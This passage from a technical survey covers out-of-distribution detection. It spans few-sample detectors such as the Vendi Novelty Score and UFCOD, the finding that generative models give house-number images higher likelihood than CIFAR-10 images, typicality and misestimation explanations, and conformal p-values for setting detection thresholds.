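The second explanation fits a surprising result from Sun and colleagues. When they kept a random 1% of the ImageNet training images, about 13 per class, and reduced $k$ from 1,000 to 10, FPR95 with contrastive training rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. A density estimate from ten neighbours has a random error of about 32%, which hardly matters when the densities of familiar and novel inputs differ by a far larger factor.

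Pasarkar and Dieng report a similar result for a detector that has no explicit density model. It builds on the Vendi Score, a measure of how diverse a collection is. For $N_c$ feature vectors of unit length from class $c$, they compute the matrix

$$\rho_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}h(x_i)h(x_i)^\top.$$

Its eigenvalues $\lambda_{c,j}$ add up to 1, and the version of the score used within classes is $1/\sum_j\lambda_{c,j}^2$. This score is 1 if all the vectors are identical and $m$ if they are spread equally over $m$ perpendicular directions. An input's novelty with respect to a class is how much the logarithm of this score rises when the input is added to the class.

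To save time and reduce noise, Pasarkar and Dieng keep only the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_c$ and its direction $u_c$. For a large class, the rise multiplied by $N_c$ is then approximately

$$2-\frac{2\,(u_c^\top h(x))^2}{\lambda_c}.$$

This averages zero over the members of the class and equals 2 for an input at right angles to $u_c$. The detector sums the values for the most probable classes, weighting each by a power of the classifier's predicted probability for that class. For some networks it also subtracts a similar score for the whole dataset, much as the relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background distance.

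Averaged over three ImageNet networks, the Vendi Novelty Score had an AUROC of 88.6% with all the training data and 89.0% with 1% of it. The difference is smaller than the reported variation of about 0.7 points, so the smaller sample did no measurable harm. The formula suggests that this is because the detector estimates only one direction and one eigenvalue per class, whereas a separate covariance matrix for each class would have about two million distinct entries for 2,048 features. However, this simpler method again assumes a shape, because it treats each class as a cluster around a single direction, much like the von Mises-Fisher model.

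Removing the predicted probabilities also lowered the AUROC, from 89.3% to 85.0% for a ResNet-50 but only from 87.5% to 87.3% for a ViT-B/16. Both the probabilities and the features come from a classifier trained on all of ImageNet. The 1% refers only to the images used to fit the detector, both here and in Sun and colleagues' experiment, so neither experiment tests what happens when the network is also trained on only 13,000 images. AdaSCALE, one of the detectors that need no stored training images, reached 92.1% on the ResNet-50.

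### Reducing each image to two numbers

Someone with only 100 familiar images can use a network trained on other data. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Geometry over Density* with a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to remove noise from images. Their model was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and they apply it without further training to images of house numbers and to the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10.

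Their detector, UFCOD, adds noise to an image at ten levels and runs the model to predict the noise $\epsilon_t$ at each level $t$. It then reduces the predictions to two numbers:

$$f_1=\sum_t\lVert\epsilon_t\rVert^2,\qquad f_2=\sum_t\lVert\epsilon_{t+1}-\epsilon_t\rVert^2.$$

The first measures the overall size of the predictions and the second how abruptly they change between levels. Li, Qin and colleagues expect both to be larger for novel images, on which the model's predictions are less reliable. The detector compares the pair $f=(f_1,f_2)$ with the pairs $f_i$ of 80 to 150 familiar reference images:

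$$T(x)=-\tau\ln\sum_i e^{-\lVert f-f_i\rVert/\tau},\qquad \tau=0.5.$$

The sum is, up to a constant factor, a two-dimensional kernel density estimate with bandwidth $\tau$, although they present it as an alternative to density estimation. Silverman calculated that two features require only 19 examples, so about 100 should be plenty.

UFCOD averaged 93.7% AUROC over 12 pairs of familiar and novel datasets. DiffPath, an earlier diffusion-based detector that uses full training sets, averaged 93.1%.

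| Familiar data | Average AUROC, UFCOD | Average AUROC, DiffPath |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 97.9% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.7% | 83.0% |

UFCOD relies on more data than its few examples. Its diffusion model was trained on about 163,000 images from CelebA, which is also the familiar data in four of the 12 pairs. Without those four pairs, UFCOD's average falls to 90.8%. The method also selects its reference images from a larger pool to cover the familiar data well, so a user needs more familiar images than the detector keeps. The larger pool seems to matter little, since choosing references at random lowered the AUROC by only one point in a separate test.

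Reducing the dimension mattered more than avoiding density estimation. On the same six diffusion features, a mixture of Gaussians had an average AUROC of 83.9%, nearest neighbours 83.7% and the Mahalanobis distance 84.5%. The two-number version with the kernel-like score reached 86.9%. Performance depended heavily on which two numbers were used. In another test, the two energies had an AUROC of 90.8%, while pairs built from first or third powers of the predictions had 60.6% and 65.5% respectively.

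Reducing each image to two energies also discards most of what distinguishes similar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, UFCOD's AUROC was 54.7%, barely above chance. Li, Qin and colleagues give 77.4% for the same pair elsewhere in the article, and their text and tables disagree on other pairs too. However, they use the lower figure when they list near-OOD detection as a limitation. More reference images would not help much if familiar and novel images have nearly the same two energies.

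## Deep generative models as density estimators

UFCOD uses a generative network only for its noise predictions, but many generative networks can compute a density for a whole image. Such a network has millions of parameters, and its density is not restricted to a fixed shape such as an ellipsoid. Training maximises the average log-density of the training images. The density a model gives an input is called the input's likelihood, and three families of model compute it in different ways.

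An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts each pixel value from the values before it. Multiplying the predictions gives an exact likelihood:

$$p(x)=\prod_{j=1}^{d}p(x_j\mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1}).$$

A normalising flow, such as Glow, is an invertible network $f$ that turns an image into a vector of the same size, which should follow a standard normal distribution $p_Z$. The rule for changing coordinates then gives the exact likelihood:

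$$\ln p(x)=\ln p_Z(f(x))+\ln\left|\det J_f(x)\right|.$$

Many of Glow's layers copy half of the values unchanged and use them to calculate how to scale and shift the other half, which makes both the inverse and the Jacobian determinant easy to compute.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) assumes that each image comes from a hidden code $z$. Its exact likelihood is an average over all possible codes, which takes too long to compute. A second network $q(z\mid x)$ therefore guesses which codes fit the image, and training maximises a lower bound:

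$$\ln p(x)\ge\mathbb E_{q(z\mid x)}\left[\ln p(x\mid z)\right]-D\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $D(Q\Vert P)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(Q/P)$ over samples from $Q$. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

Deep generative models seemed to avoid the limits of kernel estimates because their architecture builds in assumptions about images. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so one photograph supplies many examples of each local pattern. The models generated realistic new images and gave held-out images nearly the same likelihood as training images, so it seemed that Bishop's low-density rule could be applied to whole photographs.

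### Familiar-looking house numbers

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the rule and found that models could assign higher likelihood to out-of-distribution images than to in-distribution ones. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/d$, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Training images | New familiar images | Novel images |
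|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers, SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits, MNIST) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per value makes the density at a typical house-number image about $10^{994}$ times higher than at a typical new CIFAR-10 image.

PixelCNN and a VAE also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than the kind of images they were trained on, as did Glow models trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model. Averaging five separately trained models barely changed the results.

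The explanation that Nalisnick and colleagues offer is that house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average image but less variation around it. They analysed a version of Glow whose determinant is the same for every input, and approximated its log-likelihood by a quadratic around the average image. The variances of house numbers, summed over pixel positions, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in the three colour channels, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The difference in average log-likelihood is then approximately

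$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $p_Z$ and the $\alpha$ values depend on the network's weights. The expression favours house numbers for practically any weights. The approximation is crude, but it correctly predicts that fading an image towards grey raises its likelihood. The situation resembles the earlier one-feature example, in which novel inputs from $N(0,0.01)$ cluster where the density of $N(0,1)$ is highest.

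### Typical inputs are not the densest ones

In that example the low-density rule fails even with the exact density. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suspected that the same happens with images, which would make likelihood the wrong statistic however good the model is.

Their argument starts from the pattern in the earlier example with 512 features, where a standard normal density is highest at the mean but samples practically never land near it. In $d$ dimensions, the space at distance $r$ from the mean grows in proportion to $r^{d-1}$. The distance of a random sample from the mean therefore has a density proportional to

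$$r^{d-1}e^{-r^2/2},$$

which peaks at $\sqrt{d-1}$. With 3,072 dimensions, 95% of samples lie in a thin shell between 54.0 and 56.8 from the mean.

The shell is an example of a typical set, the set of inputs whose log-density is close to its average. An input belongs to the typical set if $|-\ln p(x)-H|\le\varepsilon$, where $H=-\mathbb E[\ln p(x)]$ is the entropy of the distribution and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. For the standard normal distribution, the condition is $\tfrac12\big|\lVert x\rVert^2-d\big|\le\varepsilon$. Image models show signs of the same pattern. An all-black picture had the highest likelihood of any input tested on the FashionMNIST model, but the model never generated one.

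The typicality test applies this definition to a group of $M$ inputs, with the average over the training set standing in for the entropy:

$$T=\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\ln p(x_m)-\hat H\right|.$$

Nalisnick and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile of $T$ over groups of $M$ images drawn repeatedly from a held-out familiar set. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every group of ten, with a false alarm rate of about 1%.

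The test did badly whenever novel images had likelihoods similar to those of the training images. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave pictures of letters almost the same likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of groups of 25 letter images, compared with the 5% of clothing groups it flagged by mistake. A Glow trained on celebrity faces had the same problem with CIFAR-10 images.

### Density of states estimation

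Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, traced the failure on faces to the summing of two terms in a flow's log-likelihood. A novel image can have an unusually low $\ln p_Z(f(x))$ and an unusually high log-determinant, and these deviations cancel.

Their detector, DoSE, computes several such statistics for each training image. For Glow, these are the log-likelihood and its two terms. DoSE fits a separate kernel density estimate to each statistic, which is practical because each estimate has only one dimension. It then adds up the log-densities of a new image's values. An image with rare values, whether high or low, gets a high novelty score. The name comes from physics, where the density of states counts the configurations of a system that share a given energy. A second version uses a one-class support vector machine, which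 learns a boundary around the training images' values jointly.

The table gives AUROC for single images, all with Glow. DoSE is the kernel version.

| Familiar images | Novel images | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 6.4% | 87.0% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 91.4% | 84.8% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 52.0% | 54.8% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, upside down | 50.5% | 50.1% | 53.3% |
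| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 40.4% | 63.4% | 86.1% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 98.8% |

DoSE removes the worst failures but stays close to chance on CIFAR-100 and on upside-down images, where the content or its orientation changes. The result also depends on which statistics the designer chooses. In the Gaussian example, the point at the mean is extremely unusual if the statistic is distance from the mean, but ordinary if it is the first coordinate. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues object that different notions of typicality can lead to very different detectors, with little reason to prefer one over another.

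### The case for misestimation

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute the failures to errors in the models. They argue that the true density of CIFAR-10 is zero at an image of a house number, and that the models wrongly estimate it to be high.

An impossibility theorem applies to any statistic $\phi(x)$ whose value does not determine $x$, even one computed from the exact density of the familiar data. For each such statistic, there is a novel distribution against which every test based on $\phi$ has power equal to its false alarm rate. This novel distribution leaves the distribution of $\phi$ unchanged but spreads probability differently among inputs that share a value. For example, suppose points are drawn from a two-dimensional standard normal distribution, and each is moved onto a diagonal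 line through the origin without changing its distance from the origin. The points' densities under the normal distribution do not change, so neither likelihood nor typicality can detect the move, even though all the points now lie on a line.

The theorem rules out a universal detector, but it doesn't explain why this particular pair of datasets is difficult. Zhang and colleagues also slightly overstate their case when they add that typicality is no better than chance whenever likelihood is no better than chance. If the log-likelihoods of novel images have the same average as those of in-distribution images but are more spread out, likelihood can have an AUROC of 50% while typicality does better.

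Zhang and colleagues mainly argue that the typicality explanation requires house numbers to lie within the support of CIFAR-10, with positive density. They consider this implausible, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even after infinitely many samples. They also point out that overlapping supports make perfect detection impossible. That is true, but the unavoidable error can be negligible. For example, $N(0,1)$ and $N(20,1)$ have the same support, yet the best detector errs only about once in $10^{23}$ inputs.

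Overlap also means that a wrong model can detect novel images better than the right one. Zhang and colleagues showed this with a Glow model that others had trained on CIFAR-10. They treated its distribution as the true one, so they knew the true density exactly. They then drew 40,000 images from it and trained a smaller Glow on them for only 50 epochs, or passes through the data. On new images from the true distribution, the partly trained model averaged 3.67 bits per dimension, a worse fit than the true density's 3.45. But it detected celebrity faces with an AUROC of 98%, compared with 96% for the true density, because its errors had lowered the likelihood of faces more than that of familiar images.

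This result is a problem for the expectation that a better density gives a better detector, but it is not evidence against overlap. The same thing happens whenever a detector uses a single density where the best test uses a ratio of two densities, as in the earlier example with $N(0,1)$ and $N(2,1)$.

The experiment may even support the typicality explanation. The Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers about 2.4 bits per dimension. If the Glow in this experiment behaves similarly, it would assign house numbers a much higher density than its own samples, which get 3.45 bits. This density is exact, so the difference would not come from estimation error. The Glow's distribution would then have the property that the typicality explanation needs, although the distribution of CIFAR-10 itself might not.

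Zhang and colleagues also call the typical set arbitrary. Suppose an input is a string of 100 independent digits, each of which is 1 with probability 75% and 0 otherwise. The string of all ones is the most probable input, but the typical set excludes it because typical strings have about 75 ones. Replacing one string in the set that has 75 ones with the string of all ones would keep the set the same size and raise its total probability, since the string of all ones is about $8.5\times10^{11}$ times more probable. Small size and high total probability therefore can't justify excluding the string of all ones. A designer who expects a broken sensor to produce only ones has a reason to flag that string, but the reason is an assumption about novel inputs.

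### Errors too small to notice

Zhang and colleagues show that a model that assigns too much density to house numbers need not generate them even occasionally, or fit new CIFAR-10 images badly. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million items, and a model moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 other items. Each of these is then slightly more probable than any true item, but the average negative log-likelihood of true items rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8256. If there are only 100 other items, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to have the same effect, and the average rises only to 13.8156.

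For images the numbers are far more extreme. A Glow trained on house numbers needs 2.057 bits per dimension to encode them, which suggests that there are at most about $2^{6319}$ typical house numbers. The CIFAR-10 model gives each a probability of about $2^{-7339}$, so their total probability under that model is at most about $2^{-1020}$, or $10^{-307}$. An error that small would never show up in generated pictures or in the likelihood of held-out images.

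The strongest evidence for misestimation comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues retrained PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, to raise the likelihood of clothing images and lower that of handwritten digits. The AUROC against digits rose from 9.7% to 100%, while the average log-likelihood of new clothing images fell only from $-1550$ to $-1562$. Two models can therefore fit clothing almost equally well but assign very different likelihoods to digits. Since the clothing images hardly constrain the density at digits, its high value under ordinary training must come largely from the architecture and the training method. The experiment doesn't show which model is closer to the true distribution, and it needed digits for training.

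### What would tell the explanations apart

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use an identity, due to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, that makes the disagreement precise. For familiar images from $P$, novel images from $Q$ and a model $P_\theta$ with density $p_\theta$,

$$\mathbb E_P[\ln p_\theta]-\mathbb E_Q[\ln p_\theta]=D(Q\Vert P_\theta)-D(P\Vert P_\theta)+H(Q)-H(P).$$

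The left side is negative when novel images have the higher average likelihood. With an exact model, $D(P\Vert P_\theta)$ is zero, but novel images still have the higher average likelihood if the entropy of familiar images exceeds that of novel ones by more than $D(Q\Vert P)$. If the supports are disjoint, $D(Q\Vert P)$ is infinite, so an exact model can't give novel images the higher average likelihood.

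Suppose the process behind CIFAR-10 yields an ordinary house number with some tiny probability $\delta$. Then $D(Q\Vert P)$ is about $-\log_2\delta$ bits. If we use the two Glow models' code lengths to estimate entropy, the entropy of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of house numbers by $(3.464-2.057)\times3072$, or about 4,300 bits. The exact log-density would therefore be higher on average for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images if $\delta$ were greater than about $10^{-1300}$. This estimate is rough because code lengths only bound entropies from above.

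No dataset could show whether a probability is above or below $10^{-1300}$, and Zhang and colleagues concede that disjoint support is untestable. But one labelling mistake in a billion images would be more than enough to put house numbers inside the support. The answer depends on what "the CIFAR-10 distribution" means. If it means the process of collecting and labelling pictures, mistakes included, the typicality explanation is hard to dismiss. If it means pictures that show one of the ten classes, house numbers have zero density by definition and the models are wrong.

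Researchers could separate the explanations more cleanly with an artificial source of images whose density they can compute and whose support excludes the novel images. If a model trained on samples from this source still assigned higher density to the novel images, estimation error would be the only possible cause, and researchers could vary the number of samples to find how much data removes it. The experiment with Glow as the true distribution meets only the first condition, because Glow gives every image a positive density.

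The choice of explanation matters less to someone building a detector. Zhang and colleagues agree that flagging unusually high likelihoods can help, because it corrects a known error of the models.

### Partly trained models

If extra training can make detection worse, stopping early might be a cheap improvement. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, tested this with Glow, though mainly with a different score. For each layer $l$ with weights $\theta_l$, they compute

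$$S_l(x)=\ln\left\lVert\nabla_{\theta_l}\ln p(x)\right\rVert^2,$$

which measures how strongly one more training step on $x$ would change that layer. They fit a normal distribution to each layer's values on held-out familiar images and flag inputs whose values are improbable across the layers. The table gives AUROC for single images, with full training lasting 250 epochs.

| Familiar images | Novel images | Partly trained | Fully trained |
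|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 97.7% (10 epochs) | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 86.5% (100 epochs) | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 54.1% (100 epochs) | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, reduced in size | 58.9% (100 epochs) | 70.0% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | House numbers | 89.5% (40 epochs) | 99.9% |

Early stopping helped in some cases and did considerable harm in others. The stopping point varied between familiar datasets, from the first epoch to the 150th, and seems to have been picked by comparing the results of about ten candidates, which a designer without novel examples couldn't do.

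Montazeran and Köthe report one comparison for likelihood itself, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and traffic signs as the novel data. The AUROC fell from 63.1% after 50 epochs to 55.0% after full training. They attribute the decline to growing overlap between the supports, but they measured the overlap between two histograms of likelihoods, and two sets of images can have the same likelihoods without sharing a single image. Early stopping also does not solve the original problem, since Nalisnick and colleagues found that house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training.

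### Whether the paradox persists

The reversal persists in recent models of pixels. Kim and Yoon tested ResFlow, a newer kind of flow, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the novel data, and likelihood had an AUROC of 2.6%. With the roles swapped, the AUROC was 99.7%. A typicality score raised the first figure to 88.7%, but when celebrity faces were the novel data, its AUROC was only 36.3%, compared with 63.5% for likelihood.

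They also showed that slight random noise undoes the reversal. Adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.01 to the house numbers alone, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, raised Glow's AUROC close to 100%. The digits remain perfectly legible, so the likelihood must depend heavily on how smooth the pixels are.

A real detector can't add noise only to novel images, so Kim and Yoon add more noise to images that a separate pre-trained network scores as less similar to the training images. This gave an AUROC of 99.2% for telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. The density model, a flow, contributed nothing on this pair, since feeding it only the noise gave 99.4% and using the similarity score without it gave 99.5%.

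Diffusion models generate better pictures than the older flows, and they can also provide a likelihood. Researchers can turn the noise removal that such a model learns into a smooth path from an image $x_0$ at time 0 to pure noise $x_1$ at time 1. If the path moves with velocity $v(x_t,t)$, then

$$\ln p_0(x_0)=\ln p_1(x_1)+\int_0^1\nabla\cdot v(x_t,t)\,dt.$$

The integral measures the total change in volume along the path, as the determinant does in a flow. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on CIFAR-10 pixels, and it still gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

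When trained on a classifier's features instead of pixels, the diffusion model assigned higher likelihoods to familiar data than to novel data. In larger tests, with ImageNet as the familiar data, performance depended mostly on the network that supplied the features. The average AUROC over four novel datasets was 93.2% with features from DINOv2, a network pre-trained on 142 million images without labels, and 63.8% with features from MAE, also trained without labels. Nearest neighbours did about as well on the same features, with 93.1% and 66.6%. Training on features doesn't guarantee that familiar data will receive higher likelihoods. With MAE features, the diffusion model's AUROC on photographs of plants and animals was 41.4%, which is below chance.

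Better density models are not reliably better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Li and colleagues trained flows of several sizes on celebrity faces and found that those with higher likelihoods on new faces weren't consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. This suggests that progress in generative modelling may not fix detection by itself. The result doesn't refute the misestimation explanation, which allows for large errors that held-out likelihood can't reveal.

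Researchers continue to look for alternatives to raw likelihood. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports gains from applying the typicality test to single images, using a diffusion model's likelihood bound. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) maps each image to noise with a flow and tests whether the result looks like a sample from a normal distribution.

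### Why 50,000 images can be too few

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which is plenty by ordinary standards. A model trained on too little data usually fits its training examples much better than new ones. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, that gap is only 0.078 bits per dimension, yet the model assigns higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images, by 1.075 bits per dimension.

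Yet 50,000 images are very few for estimating a density over 3,072 dimensions. At the minimax rate, halving the worst-case error for a density with two bounded derivatives takes about $10^{463}$ times as much data. A generative model can avoid needing that much data only through the assumptions in its architecture, which determine the density wherever there are no training images. A model whose assumptions are good enough to generate convincing images of animals can still assign badly wrong densities to images of house numbers.

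Collecting more training images of the same kind is unlikely to help much, because they too would show animals and vehicles. A Glow model trained on more than a million ImageNet images also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than ImageNet images. If the typicality explanation is right, this would happen even with unlimited training data.

The reversal seems to be less common in tabular data than in images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examined 47 tabular datasets and found it to be consistently rare. It attributes this to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between features, whereas neighbouring pixels in an image are strongly correlated.

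The Alzheimer's collection has few brain scans, both in absolute number and relative to the size of each scan. It contains 2,842 scans, whereas Nalisnick and colleagues assume more than 25,000 training examples for deep generative models, and each scan can have hundreds of times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image.

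## Setting the threshold from a small sample

A novelty detector needs a threshold above which it flags an input, whether its score comes from a generative model, a fitted Gaussian or a nearest-neighbour search. A plug-in test takes its threshold either from the fitted density or from the scores of the training inputs. When training examples are scarce, either method can give a false alarm rate far from the stated one.

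Suppose a designer estimates the mean and standard deviation of one normally distributed feature from ten values. A threshold 1.645 estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean should give a 5% false alarm rate. Averaged over samples of ten, the actual rate is 7.6%, mainly because setting the threshold too low adds more false alarms than setting it too high by the same amount removes. The error can be much larger with hundreds of features. Rippel and colleagues set a chi-square threshold for a 0.3% false alarm rate and got 99.8%.

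Setting the threshold from the training scores is no safer, because the detector was fitted to those same inputs. In the earlier example with 2,000 Gaussian features and 5,000 examples, a threshold that accepts 95% of the training inputs flags practically every new input from the training distribution. A nearest-neighbour detector with $k=1$ gives every training input a score of zero, because each is its own nearest neighbour, so its training scores can't be used to set a useful threshold.

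### Ranking a new score among held-out scores

The repair is to keep some familiar inputs out of the fitting and use them only to set the threshold. These inputs form the calibration set. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the standard version of this method. If the calibration inputs are $X_1,\dots,X_n$ and larger scores mean more novel, the conformal p-value of a new input $x$ is

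$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\,T(X_i)\ge T(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

The detector flags $x$ when $p(x)\le\alpha$. With 19 calibration inputs, a new input that scores higher than all of them has a p-value of $1/20$, or 5%, so a 5% test flags it. If one or more calibration inputs score at least as high, the p-value is at least 10% and the test does not flag the new input.

To see why this controls false alarms, suppose the new input is familiar. It and the calibration inputs are then $n+1$ independent draws from the same distribution, and the designer fitted $T$ without using any of them. Their scores are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Sort the scores from largest to smallest, breaking ties at random, and let $R$ be the position of the new one. By exchangeability, $R$ is equally likely to be any number from 1 to $n+1$. Without ties, $p(x)$ equals $R/(n+1)$,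 and a tie can only make $p(x)$ larger. Therefore

$$P(p(x)\le\alpha)\;\le\;P\big(R\le\alpha(n+1)\big)=\frac{\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor}{n+1}\;\le\;\alpha,$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ rounds down to a whole number.

The proof does not depend on the shape of the density, the number of features or the quality of the fit, so the result holds for any score and any distribution. The test also isn't needlessly strict. Vejling, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition*, point out that the first inequality is an equality when scores are continuous, so the false alarm rate is less than $1/(n+1)$ below $\alpha$.

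*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of the p-value makes the guarantee exact and keeps the p-value above zero. Without this correction, a new input that scores above all 19 calibration inputs would have a p-value of zero, even though a familiar input has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring that high.

The proof requires that the calibration inputs played no part in producing the score, including in training the network that computes the features. Training fits the features to the training images, so a designer who calibrates on those images will set the threshold too low. Related examples cause a similar problem. The Alzheimer's collection has about two scans per person. If one scan of a patient goes into fitting and another into calibration, the calibration score may be lower than a new patient's score. The designer should therefore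 split the collection by person.

### A valid test can still miss novel inputs

Calibration controls a detector's false alarm rate but does not improve its power to detect novel inputs. If a detector gave each input a random number as its score, a conformal threshold would still hold its false alarm rate to 5%, but the detector would catch only 5% of novel inputs.

A bad density estimate can have worse effects than that. In the earlier example with a single normal curve fitted to two clusters, nearly every calibration input has a higher anomaly score than a novel input in the middle of the gap, so the novel input's conformal p-value is close to 1. The test is valid but will not flag that input.

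Unstable parameter estimates also reduce the detector's power, even after calibration. With 2,000 features and a shift of length 8, a Mahalanobis detector with the exact covariance and a 5% false alarm rate catches about 27% of novel inputs. If the designer estimates the covariance from 5,000 examples and calibrates the threshold to the same false alarm rate, the detector catches about 20%. With 2,500 examples, it catches about 12%.

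Bates and colleagues saw the same pattern on real data. They used an isolation forest, which gives high novelty scores to points that a few random splits can separate from the rest of the data. They set the threshold so that, on average, at most 20% of the flagged inputs would be false alarms. The detector caught 98% of the outliers in the Shuttle dataset, 1.2% in Cover, and practically none in ALOI. All three datasets had 2,000 calibration examples, so the differences probably came from the score.

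### How many calibration examples a test needs

With $n$ calibration examples, the smallest possible conformal p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a 5% test needs at least 19 examples, a 1% test 99 and a 0.1% test 999. With 98 examples, a 1% test never flags anything, however extreme the input. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) recommends choosing the size of the calibration set according to the smallest p-value the application requires.

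Having just enough examples brings a further problem, because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that a designer might have drawn. A hospital draws one set and keeps its threshold, which may be too high or too low. With $n=19$ and a 5% test, the threshold is the largest calibration score. The true false alarm rate $F$ exceeds some value $t$ only if all 19 calibration scores fall outside the top share $t$ of familiar scores, so

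$$P(F>t)=(1-t)^{19}.$$

This is the Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19. Its mean is 5%, as the guarantee requires, but $F$ lies between 0.3% and 14.6% with probability 90%. It has a 38% chance of exceeding 5% and a 14% chance of exceeding 10%.

Bates and colleagues give the general result, which they credit to Vladimir Vovk. The true false alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell=\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$. The next table shows the range that contains the true rate nine times in ten.

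| Calibration examples | 5% test | 1% test |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.3% to 14.6% | Never flags anything |
| 99 | 2.0% to 9.0% | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 999 | 3.9% to 6.2% | 0.5% to 1.6% |

The relative spread is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so a stricter test needs more examples for the same relative precision. An uncertain threshold also lowers power somewhat. In the example with familiar inputs from $N(0,1)$ and novel ones from $N(3,1)$, the exact 5% threshold catches 91% of novel inputs, while a threshold set from 19 examples catches about 85% on average.

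A designer who wants assurance about one particular threshold can get it with more data. If the threshold is the largest of 59 calibration scores, the chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds 5% is $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%, so the designer can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%. However, this makes the test stricter than necessary, with an average false alarm rate of 1.7%.

Bates and colleagues extend this kind of assurance to every threshold at once. They replace each conformal p-value with a larger one, chosen so that for 90% of calibration sets the false alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ whatever $\alpha$ the user picks. With 1,000 calibration examples, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.0046.

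The guarantee is also an average over different kinds of familiar input. A detector can flag 10% of one class and none of another and still have a 5% rate overall. Calibrating each class separately would fix this, but a 5% test requires at least 19 calibration examples per class, which rare classes may not have. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, consider a similar problem with bicycle rentals, where a count that is normal at eight in the morning may be unusual at another time. Earlier localised p-values give more weight to calibration examples from similar circumstances. This reduces the effective number of examples, so these p-values can perform worse than ordinary conformal ones. To compensate, Wu and colleagues add the unlabelled test inputs to the estimate and correct for the novel inputs among them.

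### Testing many inputs together

When novel inputs are rare, a detector with a low false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms, as in the earlier example with one novel scan in a hundred. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of familiar inputs among those flagged, where the share is defined as zero if the detector flags nothing.

The usual way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of $m$ inputs from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$. It then flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values.

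This procedure can fail under some kinds of dependence between p-values, and conformal p-values depend on one another because they share a calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, all the new inputs get small p-values together. Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence is of a positive kind under which the procedure still holds the FDR to at most $\alpha$.

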